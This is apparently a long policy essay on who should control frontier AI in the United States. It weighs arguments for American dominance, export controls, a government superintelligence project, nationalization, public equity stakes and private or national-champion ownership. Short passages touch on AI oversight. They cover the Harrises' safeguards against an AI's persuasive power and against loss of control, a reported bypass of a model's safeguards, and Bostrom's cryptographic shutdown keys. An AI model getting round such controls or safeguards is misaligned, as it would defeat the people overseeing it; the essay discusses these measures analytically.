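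The most ambitious aim is lasting dominance, "unquestioned and unchallenged". In a 2024 essay that Amadori and colleagues quote, Amodei hoped democracies might turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage and an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The denial argument may show that China should not dominate the world, but it does not by itself justify American dominance, because a balance of power would also prevent Chinese dominance. An advocate of American dominance has to show either that no balance can last, because the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest, or that the United States can be trusted with supremacy whoever its future presidents are.

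Aschenbrenner relies mostly on the idea that no balance of power can last. He prefers democracy because he thinks nobody knows the right values, but that also counts against giving any country permanent supremacy, which would let it impose its own values. He admits that whoever held superintelligence would face a "terrible temptation" to do so.

Anthropic's paper shows how easily one aim becomes another. It calls for "breathing room" for democracies, which is insurance, and leverage over Beijing, which is bargaining power. But the lead in its good scenario is also "commanding and expanding", though insurance does not require a lead that keeps growing.

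### Chips, copying and exports

The policies follow from the belief that China's main shortage is computing power. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that chips and the machines that make them are the most important factor within America's control. Chhabra said China was doing well in energy and talent and lagged meaningfully only in compute. More chips let a company run more experiments, which lead to better methods, so an advantage in hardware tends to grow. Some people worry that export controls push China to develop its own chips faster. Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in that effort years before the controls began.

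The export controls have gaps. Federal prosecutors have accused a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Chinese companies can also legally rent such chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to close that gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic's paper came out in May. The Action Plan proposes features that would reveal a chip's location, controls on the components of chipmaking machines, and tariffs to press reluctant allies to follow the controls.

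Anthropic also wants to stop Chinese companies from copying American models by distillation, training one model on another's answers. It says these companies open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers, which gives them much of the benefit of American research at a fraction of the cost. It wants Congress to make clear that this is illegal and to help American companies share information about it. Aschenbrenner had worried more about theft of the weights and the research secrets behind them, so his first priority was to tighten security at the laboratories.

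Selling American AI abroad is meant to keep other countries from depending on Chinese AI. In July 2025 Trump signed an order promoting exports of "full-stack" packages of chips, data centres, models and applications (VOA, *Trump Advances US Leadership in AI*). The Action Plan offers these packages to any country that will join "America's AI alliance".

Advocates of an American lead disagree about how freely to sell chips to China. Those who want market share count such sales as a gain, while those who want a lead in capability object that they help a rival. The administration has been somewhat looser about these sales than its predecessor. Chhabra told the senators that relaxing export controls could one day look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Amodei complains that people who talk of spreading the American stack treat AI as an ordinary trade issue.

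None of these measures requires the government to own an AI company, and many people who want America to stay ahead would oppose government ownership. In the Action Plan, the White House credits private companies with American innovation and wants them free of "bureaucratic red tape". In *Trump sees the China threat* (July 2026), Brian Babin, a Republican congressman, wrote that the race depends on good policy, not government control. Chhabra wants the armed forces to have several competing suppliers of AI. He says America learned the need for this from bad experience with other military equipment.

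Amodei fears that a government with sole command of powerful AI could turn it on its own citizens, for example by using drones that obey unlawful orders human soldiers might refuse. He has the same worry about companies, and thinks AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either. He would keep AI companies private but let the government block dangerous models. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expected a government project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence.

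### The charge of self-interest

Many of the people who say America must win stand to make money if it does. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) traced the talk of beating China largely to the AI industry, which had direct access to the White House through Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks. Karpf pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, was preparing to go public, and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his Stanford Digital Economy Lab biography (2024).

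Anthropic's main answer is that it has put its principles ahead of its business. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies whose majority owners are in China, wherever those companies operate, and Chhabra said no other frontier company had gone as far. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. The laws he asks for would also bind Anthropic. The company says it objects to the Chinese Communist Party, not to the Chinese people or the country's AI researchers, whose achievements it respects.

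Anthropic has turned away paying customers, which is better evidence of sincerity than any statement. But the policies it recommends would also help its business. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, a ban on distillation protects its product, and export promotion brings it customers. This doesn't make the denial argument wrong, since people can profit from giving good advice. Still, the argument's premises, especially the claims about how far behind China is and how dangerous it would be if China caught up, need support from people who would gain nothing from the policies.

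The other answer is that everyone should share the benefits. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would pool chips, coordinate approval of new medicines and help bring AI's benefits to developing countries. Members would keep full authority over their affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. Aschenbrenner would share the peaceful benefits with China too. The Trump administration makes a similar offer to its partners. At a summit in India in February, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, invited other countries to build on American technology for the good of their own peoples, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He rejected global governance of AI in the same speech.

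All of these offers come with conditions. China would have to accept American terms, and countries that buy the American stack would depend on American suppliers. Amodei wants to make membership of his coalition attractive and "the costs of remaining outside it clear". Democracies would found the coalition and set its standards, which a poor country that joined later would have to meet.

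## The case for a single project run by the government

Most people who want America to stay ahead in AI would have private companies build it. Those who would put the government in charge fall into two camps. One comes from the AI industry and national security circles, and thinks no company is fit to guard or command a weapon. It wants a secret government project to reach superintelligence before China does. The other camp thinks that anyone with power over everyone should answer to voters, not shareholders. The fullest plan for public ownership calls for open models and for abandoning the pursuit of AGI.

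### A weapon that companies cannot guard

Aschenbrenner's main claim in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, is a forecast that government officials will take charge of AI once they understand what it can do, whatever anyone recommends. He also recommends a government project, as the only sane choice among bad ones.

Aschenbrenner envisions an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which the state would not have to own the companies. The leading AI companies would "voluntarily" merge their efforts in a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He points out that private companies would have an unusually large role for a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies make parts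 of nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a complete one.

He thinks the danger of theft is enough to justify the project. He doubts that any private company could stop China's intelligence service if it made stealing an American model its first priority. A proper defence would require extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, and government protection for the data centres.

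Aschenbrenner also expects competition to push companies through an intelligence explosion without enough care, and he thinks regulation would be too slow to help. He imagines a week in which safety measurements look ambiguous and delaying the next training run by three months seems wise, but intelligence agencies report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He thinks someone would have to decide then whether to delay, because rules written years earlier would not settle it.

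Aschenbrenner also thinks a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal. Elected governments already control weapons that could kill most of their citizens, but courts, constitutions and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained that power for centuries. He writes that the AI companies' own checks failed their first test, presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days.

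These arguments support different degrees of government involvement. The military and intelligence agencies can guard a privately owned data centre, so the danger of theft supports state protection more than state command. A merger would end the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, but the pressure in Aschenbrenner's example comes from China, and a government project would face it too. Only the argument about command requires the state to be in charge, and it depends on AI becoming the decisive weapon he expects.

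He wants the Senate to confirm the project's leaders, because Congress and even the vice president knew nothing of the Manhattan Project. He also wants allies to take part and offers the 1943 Quebec Agreement as a model, though it is an awkward precedent because Congress shut Britain out three years later.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission used the same analogy in November 2024. In the first item of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations*, it asked Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, a definition closer to superintelligence. The commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign large multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give AI supplies a "DX rating",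 the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

The recommendation is a procurement plan, despite the talk of a Manhattan Project. The companies would keep their owners and could keep competing, and the recommendation contains nothing about theft, safety or command. The commissioners unanimously approved the annual report that contained it (Cleveland, 2024, *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*), but they were voting on 32 recommendations at once.

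### The plan for a superintelligence project

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed work on how such a project might run. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and special forces operators. They do not settle on one legal form for the project, and they want most of their security measures adopted whether or not it goes ahead.

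They argue that until the companies are secure, America has no lead to protect. American intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies do, so the Chinese government could learn of a breakthrough at OpenAI before the American government does. They think China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. A researcher at one lab told them of a running joke that the lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab". A former special forces operator estimated that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a large data centre, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months.

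Most of these sources are anonymous and whole paragraphs of the argument are redacted, so outsiders can't check the most alarming parts. Public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who passed AI secrets to Chinese firms, prove that theft happens but not that China has everything.

The Harrises want the government to delay China's progress and secure the American labs first, and only then push towards superintelligence. The delay would include active operations against Chinese AI projects. They admit that this risks escalation, but they think a race to superintelligence will provoke sabotage in any case. The project could not be hidden either, because a data centre large enough for it would use too much power to conceal.

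The Harrises would probably choose the Department of Energy if a single department were to own the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, security and nuclear non-proliferation. But most of the specialists they consulted, including people inside government, doubted that officials could run the project day to day. The Harrises would therefore have the government oversee the project, including its security, control of the AI and the chain of command, while companies supplied the technical expertise. Private investors would pay for much of the work and earn returns on any models that were safe to sell. Public money would pay for what investors neglect, mainly security and oversight.

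The most original part of the plan is its treatment of the chain of command. The Harrises write that if everything else worked, a few people would control the most powerful technology ever made, and a political appointee with a four-year term might hold more power than any leader in history. Their model is the rules for nuclear weapons, which sometimes let commanders act without waiting for the president, but only within narrow limits. A superintelligence project would likewise have to separate urgent decisions, which a small group could make, from those that need the approval of someone more accountable to voters.

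They also propose these safeguards:

- Overseers would talk directly to the researchers, who would have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems.
- Nobody could question the AI alone once its powers of persuasion passed a certain level.
- The project would be able to halt development after a serious security breach, or if control of the AI or the oversight itself looked likely to fail.

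The Harrises think all of this would have to be in place early, because they doubt that anyone could fix an excessive concentration of power afterwards. But they leave the hardest questions open, such as how many people must approve a major decision and how to remove a compromised leader. They also see that oversight conflicts with their other aims, because it slows the work down and brings more people into a project that must stay small to stay secret.

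### Voters instead of shareholders

The case for public ownership does not depend on China or even on superintelligence. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders published their version in August 2026 as *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They recall that people who feared corporate AI founded OpenAI and Anthropic, which then became corporate giants. They doubt the business will last, because a model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months, and competitors give away models that are nearly as good.

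If investors abandon the AI companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to step in and split their work in two. Research would go to public agencies like the national laboratories, supervised by Congress. The data centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what they charge. The agencies would train models only on properly licensed data, take no advertising, and try to build useful models instead of AGI. Executives and investors would get no generous payout. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

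The proposal depends on a crash, which looks remote for Anthropic. The company went public in November in the largest initial offering on record, according to the Associated Press, and ended its first day of trading worth about $1.75 trillion. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that the timing is unclear, but they don't explain why voters should wait for a crash. If companies with power over everyone should answer to the public, a profitable one needs public control at least as much as a bankrupt one.

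In a column on 30 October, Ackerman called for immediate nationalization, which many readers took to mean a bailout. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) clarified that the owners should get nothing, or in the words of his subtitle, "$20 and bus fare". A reader had told him that France paid industry huge sums for its nationalizations in the 1980s, and he did not want to repeat that. He sees the issue as one of sovereignty, of whether the people or a handful of rich men rule.

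Ackerman bases his case on the AI industry's own statements and policy positions. A senior researcher at Anthropic puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade above 10%, but still works there. Anthropic has also backed a draft bill that would let regulators block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Ackerman describes this as permission to kill up to 50, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not excuse harm below it. He makes a stronger point when he asks why private companies should set the terms on which everyone else accepts such risks.

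### The argument over shares in June 2026

Politicians were debating a milder idea, giving the public a stake in AI companies. Altman had been privately suggesting that the government take a stake, and in April he proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in the growth. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further on 2 June with a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, collect dividends, vote and send representatives to the companies' boards, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

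Three days later Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. That morning his former AI adviser, David Sacks, had warned that nationalization would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said he had been telling other technology bosses for six months that the government would nationalize them.

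Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate its shares and that Anthropic was staying out. In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accused Trump's supporters of hypocrisy because they had spent years calling Democrats socialists.

Sacks, Karp and Techdirt all spoke of nationalization, but a government that owns shares in a company gets money more readily than control. The 5% stake that Altman has suggested would leave managers free to release whatever they liked. Senator Sanders's proposed fund might have enough votes to stop them. The table shows how far the proposals differ.

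| Proposal | Who would own the companies | Who would direct the work | What present owners would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Shareholders | The companies, under government contracts | Contracts and first call on supplies |
| Aschenbrenner | Mostly shareholders, through a joint venture | The government, with the merged labs | Civilian business once the danger has passed |
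| Harris and Harris | Left open | The companies, under government supervision | Returns on models that are safe to sell |
| Schneier and Sanders | The public, if the companies fail | Public agencies and utilities | No golden parachute |
| Ackerman | The public | The state | Nothing |
| Senator Sanders | Shareholders and a public fund, about half each | The companies, with public directors on their boards | The other half of their shares |
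| Trump | Shareholders, with a federal stake of unstated size | The companies | Partnership with the government |

### How Washington could take control

The most straightforward route is to buy the companies. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, so a takeover for the price of Ackerman's bus fare would end up in court. A fair price would be enormous, because Anthropic's value after its first day of trading was roughly what Congress approves for all discretionary spending in a year. Google's AI lab would be even harder to buy, because it is part of a much larger business that depends on its models. Schneier and Sanders's plan would cost the least, because the government would buy companies that investors have abandoned.

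The courts could also block a president who tried to seize the companies by decree. Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

Ackerman sees the Defense Production Act as "the lever of victory". The act allows the government to put its own orders ahead of private ones. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review recounts. These powers are useful, but much narrower than a right to take a company without paying for it.

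The government can also use contracts to influence companies without seizing them. A company that earns much of its income from classified work will listen to the government, which can make co-operation with other labs a condition of payment. Aschenbrenner's joint venture and the Commission's programme would both depend on such contracts. But a company can turn a contract down, and Anthropic has refused some of the Pentagon's terms.

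Licensing requirements are harder for companies to refuse, and the government can sometimes restrict models without a licensing law. In an order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked companies to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before release, but the order explicitly created no licensing system. According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, the Commerce Department used export controls ten days later to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then allowed them back on 1 July. Officials were worried about a reported way to bypass the safeguards on one of the models, Fable 5, though Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions.

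Security clearances would give the government a say over whom the companies employ, because nobody without clearance can do classified work. The Harrises say that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American labs are Chinese nationals, so strict rules would remove many of the people a project needs. They also think official vetting takes far too long, and would use private background checks instead.

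### Gradual control or one project

These tools make soft nationalization more likely than one consolidated project, because officials can get most of what they want without buying the labs. They could place permanent inspectors in the labs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants, or require the labs to vet their customers. They could even replace a company's managers. In 2008 the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while their shares continued to trade.

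A direct takeover would raise disputes over compensation, patents, liability and competition law all at once, and The Cairo Review doubts that anyone could settle them quickly. It expects the labs to end up like weapons manufacturers, privately owned but bound to the state by clearances, reporting duties and government priority in a crisis. Control would grow more through improvised responses to emergencies than through legislation. The next step could follow a much more dangerous model, a training run that officials discover too late, military dependence on AI, or a Chinese breakthrough. Each step would also give foreign customers who fear that Washington might switch off an American model more reason to choose a Chinese one that they can download and keep.

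Aschenbrenner's forecast resembles soft nationalization in that he too expects the government to work through contracts. The main difference is that he expects the companies to merge by 2028, though for now they remain fierce rivals.

History gives some reason to doubt that they must merge. Armies depend on electricity, steel, computers and the internet, and no government needed a Manhattan Project to secure them. Private companies supply most of these things to everyone, and the state keeps secret only the last few steps that turn them into weapons. An enemy with electricity and steel still can't build a stealth bomber. If AI is similar, and useful to an army only once engineers have combined it with secret data and equipment, the government can protect that data and equipment and leave the industry alone.

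The atomic bomb was unusual because it was useful only as a weapon. A powerful AI model falls somewhere between the bomb and electricity, since Mythos could find and exploit software flaws without any secret military equipment. The more a model can do from the data centre alone, the less it resembles electricity. Even then, the government might need to restrict only the most dangerous models, as it did in June.

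### Slow officials, lost talent and fewer ideas

Critics of a government project say bureaucracy would ruin it. Aschenbrenner concedes much of this and expects officials to be "incredibly late and hamfisted". After Einstein's letter, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, and Szilard thought slow officials delayed the bomb project by at least a year. But the same government then built the bomb, and in 2020 it made trillions of dollars available within weeks of taking Covid seriously. To limit bureaucracy, the Harrises propose keeping officials out of daily operations and asking Congress for money that does not expire at the end of each budget year.

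The government would struggle to find that much money. Schneier and Sanders put all the research Congress funds at $200 billion, less than a third of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend this year. A public lab with narrower aims might need much less money, but a project meant to beat China to superintelligence would not.

Researchers might also leave. Schneier and Sanders would pay civil service salaries and let anyone who objects go elsewhere. That could work after a crash, when few private labs could offer more, but in the present market most researchers would leave. Aschenbrenner would keep researchers with private employers, who can pay more, and he appeals to their sense of duty. His security rules would still drive some of them away.

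China's behaviour supports this objection, because even Beijing has mostly steered its AI companies without taking them over. According to the Cairo Review, this is because Chinese labs need elite engineers, open research networks and room to experiment, and a nationalized lab could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

A single project would also remove competitors who try different methods. Schneier and Sanders reply that public laboratories helped to produce spaceflight and nuclear power, and that co-operation would save the money and electricity that companies now spend on competing training runs. A large project can also pursue several methods at once, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium and plutonium. But the leaders of a single project would choose which methods to fund, and a researcher whose idea they rejected would have no rival company to take it to.

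Aschenbrenner expects private competition to return once the immediate danger has passed. Boeing, for example, built bombers for the air force before using what it had learned to make the 707 airliner. But the public would have to wait for some of the benefits, and the people running the project would decide when the danger was over.

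## The case for leaving AI with private companies, or with one chosen company

Many people consider competition among AI companies the public's best protection, and a single government project would end it. Others want private companies in charge for different reasons. Amodei thinks a careful company near the front can make its rivals more careful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom would let people worldwide buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Some large companies argue that America should avoid weakening its strongest firms, because doing so would help China.

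### Competition as a safeguard

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published an argument against state control of AI in June 2026, during the debate over public stakes in AI companies. He rejects minority stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" as well as outright nationalization. He argues that all three would end with officials deciding which companies deserve support, which technical methods to develop and which uses are acceptable.

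Thierer sees the market as a way of finding out what works. Companies try many designs, and most fail. A few years ago, the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies, so a government choosing favourites then might well have missed them.

Thierer also expects favouritism, drawing on the work of the economist Alfred Kahn. In 1971 Kahn explained how even a well-meaning regulator comes to treat the interests of existing companies as the public's, because it is responsible for the industry's performance and depends on those companies to deliver it. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the board was beyond reform and helped to abolish it. Thierer thinks AI companies with the state as a partner would likewise compete for officials' favour, then use it to keep newcomers out.

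His last worry, about speech, is that officials with a stake in an AI company could press it to change what its models will discuss. People get more and more of their information from these models. Thierer notes that the Trump administration has acquired stakes in a dozen companies within a year, and that it used its special rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters' licences because he disliked their coverage of the Iran war. Thierer would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

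These examples make a good case against giving politicians a shareholder's influence over AI, but they are weaker support for the belief that power will stay dispersed if the state keeps out. Only three companies are at the frontier, and a private owner can also slant a model's answers. Thierer's argument therefore supports competition more than private ownership. He also treats AI mainly as an information technology and says little about models that work as weapons, which are the main reason Aschenbrenner and the Harrises want the government in charge.

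### The careful builder

Amodei believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, but he runs Anthropic, a company that builds AI. In his defence, he argues first that many others can build powerful AI too. He also thinks that the risk isn't fixed, because developers' choices can change it. So he asks whether the industry is safer with Anthropic in it than without it.

Amodei thinks it is, because of what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, which other companies can adopt. Its responsible practices attract good researchers, which gives competitors a reason to match those practices. Its published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. Amodei says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind.

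Amodei's best example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, and when they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He reports that customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so the risk of losing them might push companies to adopt safety practices. This pressure should work best for practices that cost little. A company might publish safety reports to avoid losing staff, yet still refuse to delay a model worth billions of dollars.

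Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. The leading company has the most influence over the others, but by being ahead it also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that a company that isn't in the lead can still have some influence, which raises the question of why Anthropic needs to lead. He says Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, despite many mistakes. There is some evidence of imitation. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and the White House accord in September then urged the whole industry to take similar steps.

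The strategy works, though, only if the safety measures that competitors copy reduce danger more than their rush to keep up increases it. Nobody has measured either effect, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic. Other founders can also reason as Amodei did, and each one who trusts their own company to be the careful one adds another competitor. Amodei doesn't think good examples are enough, so he also wants laws that would bind everyone.

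His critics object to those laws. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, wrote in The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers* (May 2026) that Anthropic wants Americans to treat its corporate interests as "synonymous with the national interest". He thinks Anthropic puts the intelligence of models above their price and how widely they are used because it sells the most intelligent ones. He says most businesses would rather have 80% of the capability for 20% of the cost. He also argues that the safety rules Anthropic recommends would become so complicated that only Anthropic could navigate them.

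Some of this criticism is unfair. Leamer accuses Anthropic of wanting broad limits on open models, but he infers this from its warnings about Chinese ones. The testing law that Amodei proposed in June would cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, so it would exempt most start-ups and universities. But it would still apply to a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would find the cost harder to bear than Anthropic would.

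Leamer also calls the arrangement undemocratic. That objection would apply even if Anthropic's motives were good, because voters did not choose Amodei to decide how much care is enough. Amodei partly agrees. He compares the danger to the East India Company, a British trading firm that took on many of the powers of a state, and says AI companies need more internal checks than other businesses. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold it to its mission.

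### Shares for the whole world

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes keeping AGI in private hands but spreading the ownership much more widely. Companies would build AGI under ordinary corporate law, and almost anyone on earth could buy shares in them. Bostrom calls the model "very imperfect" and defends it by comparing it with the alternatives.

Individuals, pension funds, charities and governments, including China's, would own the company, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. Its managers would decide what to build and whom to sell it to, and shareholders would vote as they do in other companies. The host government, presumably the American one, would regulate the company and could block a product or halt development. In return, the government would promise not to nationalize the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners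 to sell their shares. Investors would receive the profits, which governments would tax both where the company is based and where its shareholders live.

In the single-company version, the host government would help one company get far ahead by giving it subsidies and tax breaks, limiting competitors' access to chips, and allowing it to buy up those competitors. With no close rival, the company could pause to test its safeguards without losing its lead. The version with several companies is close to the present situation. Competition would lower prices and limit each company's power, but if one refused to sell something harmful, another might sell it instead. Bostrom does not choose between the two, but he suggests that people who think of AGI as an ordinary technology should prefer several companies, while those who fear losing control of it may want only one.

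Anthropic's stock market listing in November moved the industry a little closer to the model, because investors can now buy shares without the company's invitation.

Bostrom argues that private ownership would be fairer to the world than an American government project. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so nationalization would exclude the other 95.8%. He compares the two options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake and foreigners had none, the coefficient would equal the share of people left out, about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. Taxes would increase private ownership's advantage, as would competition that passed some of the profits on to customers.

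The comparison is weak because it assumes that people would own AGI companies as widely as they own shares in general, when founders and early investors usually keep a large part of a young company. It also treats money and influence as the same thing. If the United States owned an AI project, a poor American would have one vote, like everyone else, but she would have almost no say in a company whose shares she can't afford.

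Bostrom has other reasons for preferring his model to nationalization. It needs much less public money, it suits the people who now run and fund AI companies, and it leaves the company and the government each with enough power to obstruct the other. Foreign governments that could share in the profits might also feel less need to race or to sabotage the leader.

An international project could be even more inclusive. Bostrom concedes that many countries would find a project run by governments more dignified than an American corporation, and they might pay less American tax on their share of the profits. But governments would have to negotiate a treaty and find the money, whereas a company could rely on existing corporate law. Secrets would also be hard to keep in a project with staff from many countries. Bostrom expects rich and powerful Americans who own shares in the company to resist a seizure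 by their own government. Multinational companies in unstable countries take on prominent local families as co-investors for the same protection.

### Where Bostrom's model breaks

The greatest weakness of the model is that the host government could seize the company. A later Congress could repeal any promise not to nationalize it. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad and giving a group of countries cryptographic keys. The American data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. If Washington seized the company, two-thirds of them, for example, could together shut down the American data centres by withholding their messages. It is hard to imagine a president accepting this for a technology on which the armed forces depend.

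Washington could also leave the shares alone and ban the export of the best models. Chinese investors would then collect dividends from AI that China was not allowed to use. Bostrom recognises this problem and expects rivals to continue their own projects, though perhaps with less urgency. He also thinks very fast progress would leave no time for ordinary regulation, and that officials might have to meet the company regularly or work inside it. His model would then be close to soft nationalization.

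Unequal wealth limits who could take part. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He argues that they would probably have even less under a Manhattan Project, and that governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf. But the governments of the poorest countries have little money for this.

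Even shareholders may have little control. In Bostrom's example, a company has three classes of share, which carry one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Founders who held 1% of the shares, all in the 1,000-vote class, would have about 91% of the votes if everyone else held one-vote shares. He notes that Alphabet and Meta already sell shares to the public while a few insiders keep control. In many other companies, fund managers vote on behalf of savers. Three of them, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom likens fund managers to elected representatives, but they don't campaign for office, and few savers know how they vote.

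### What a national champion gives and gets

Bostrom's single company would be a national champion with foreign shareholders. Governments can offer such a company everything he lists, from tax breaks to the freedom to buy up competitors. In return, they usually ask for jobs, investment, secure products and priority access to whatever the company makes. Bostrom writes that the US government also places inspectors in defence companies' factories and can limit foreign ownership of those companies.

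*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) summarises the usual argument for national champions, then attacks it. According to that argument, America depends on its leading companies to stay ahead of China, so restraining them, for example through regulation or antitrust lawsuits, helps China win. The argument is most plausible where size matters, as it does in frontier AI.

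Google used the argument after a federal court ruled in August 2024 that it had illegally monopolised the search market. The Justice Department wanted the company to sell its Chrome browser and its investments in other AI companies. Google replied that national security required it to keep the investments, and in March 2025 the department dropped its demand that Google sell them and asked only for advance notice of future deals, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The next month Google warned in *DOJ's sweeping remedies would harm America's economy and technological leadership* that the remaining proposals would hold back innovation during "a fiercely competitive global race with China". Daniel Castro, from outside the company, made a similar case in *How DOJ's Proposal to Break Up Google Would Hurt U.S. Competitiveness*.

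The government's lawyer told the judge that AT&T and Microsoft had made much the same argument in their own monopoly cases, Courthouse News reported. One of Google's witnesses could not explain why a breakup would threaten national security. In September 2025 the judge rejected the government's most sweeping proposals (Koenig, 2025, *DOJ's Slater Says Google Search Fixes Set AI 'Foundation'*) but ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, including AI companies. It is hard to tell how much the argument about China influenced the ruling.

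### The merger of HPE and Juniper

A merger in the networking industry left a much fuller record. In January 2024 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) agreed to buy Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies were the second and third largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations, and a year later the Justice Department sued to stop the deal. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

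HPE hired lobbyists with connections to the administration. It offered an "Invest in America" plan, with more than $70 billion of investment over five years, a bigger factory in Wisconsin and $50 million for university engineering programmes. It later added commitments on American jobs and on visas for foreign workers. A lobbyist and HPE's chief legal officer took the national security case for the merger to the deputy director of the CIA and a senior Pentagon official.

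Gail Slater, the head of the department's antitrust division, told HPE in June 2025 that she did not believe creating national champions would make the country safer. HPE then appealed to her superiors, who settled the case within weeks. The settlement allowed the merger but required HPE to license some of Juniper's software and sell a product line with about 0.1% of the market. The final text did not include the investment promises, and HPE says there was no side deal. The department dismissed two of Slater's deputies for what it called insubordination, and she resigned the following February.

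The judge approved the settlement in August 2026 on competition grounds. He did not think it would fully make up for the lost competition, but the government might have lost at trial or dropped the case. The merged company would have about 27% of the market, and courts generally presume that a merger is illegal only when that share reaches 30%. He also found that HPE should have disclosed its contacts with security officials. The public learned the details only because a group of states intervened.

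We can't know how much the security argument influenced the department's leaders, but the case shows that a company's claim that its growth serves the nation is hard to test when made in private. HPE doesn't build frontier AI, and an AI company would have more secrets to cite and find more officials willing to listen.

### The reply that competition makes industries stronger

The court record also contains evidence for Slater's view. In 2019 Juniper bought a start-up called Mist, whose software uses AI to manage networks, and Juniper's North American market share rose from 1.7% to 10.7% in five years. HPE responded with a project to improve its own AI features and a training programme called "Beat Mist". Customers got better products from both companies because the smaller one put pressure on the larger, and the merger ended that competition.

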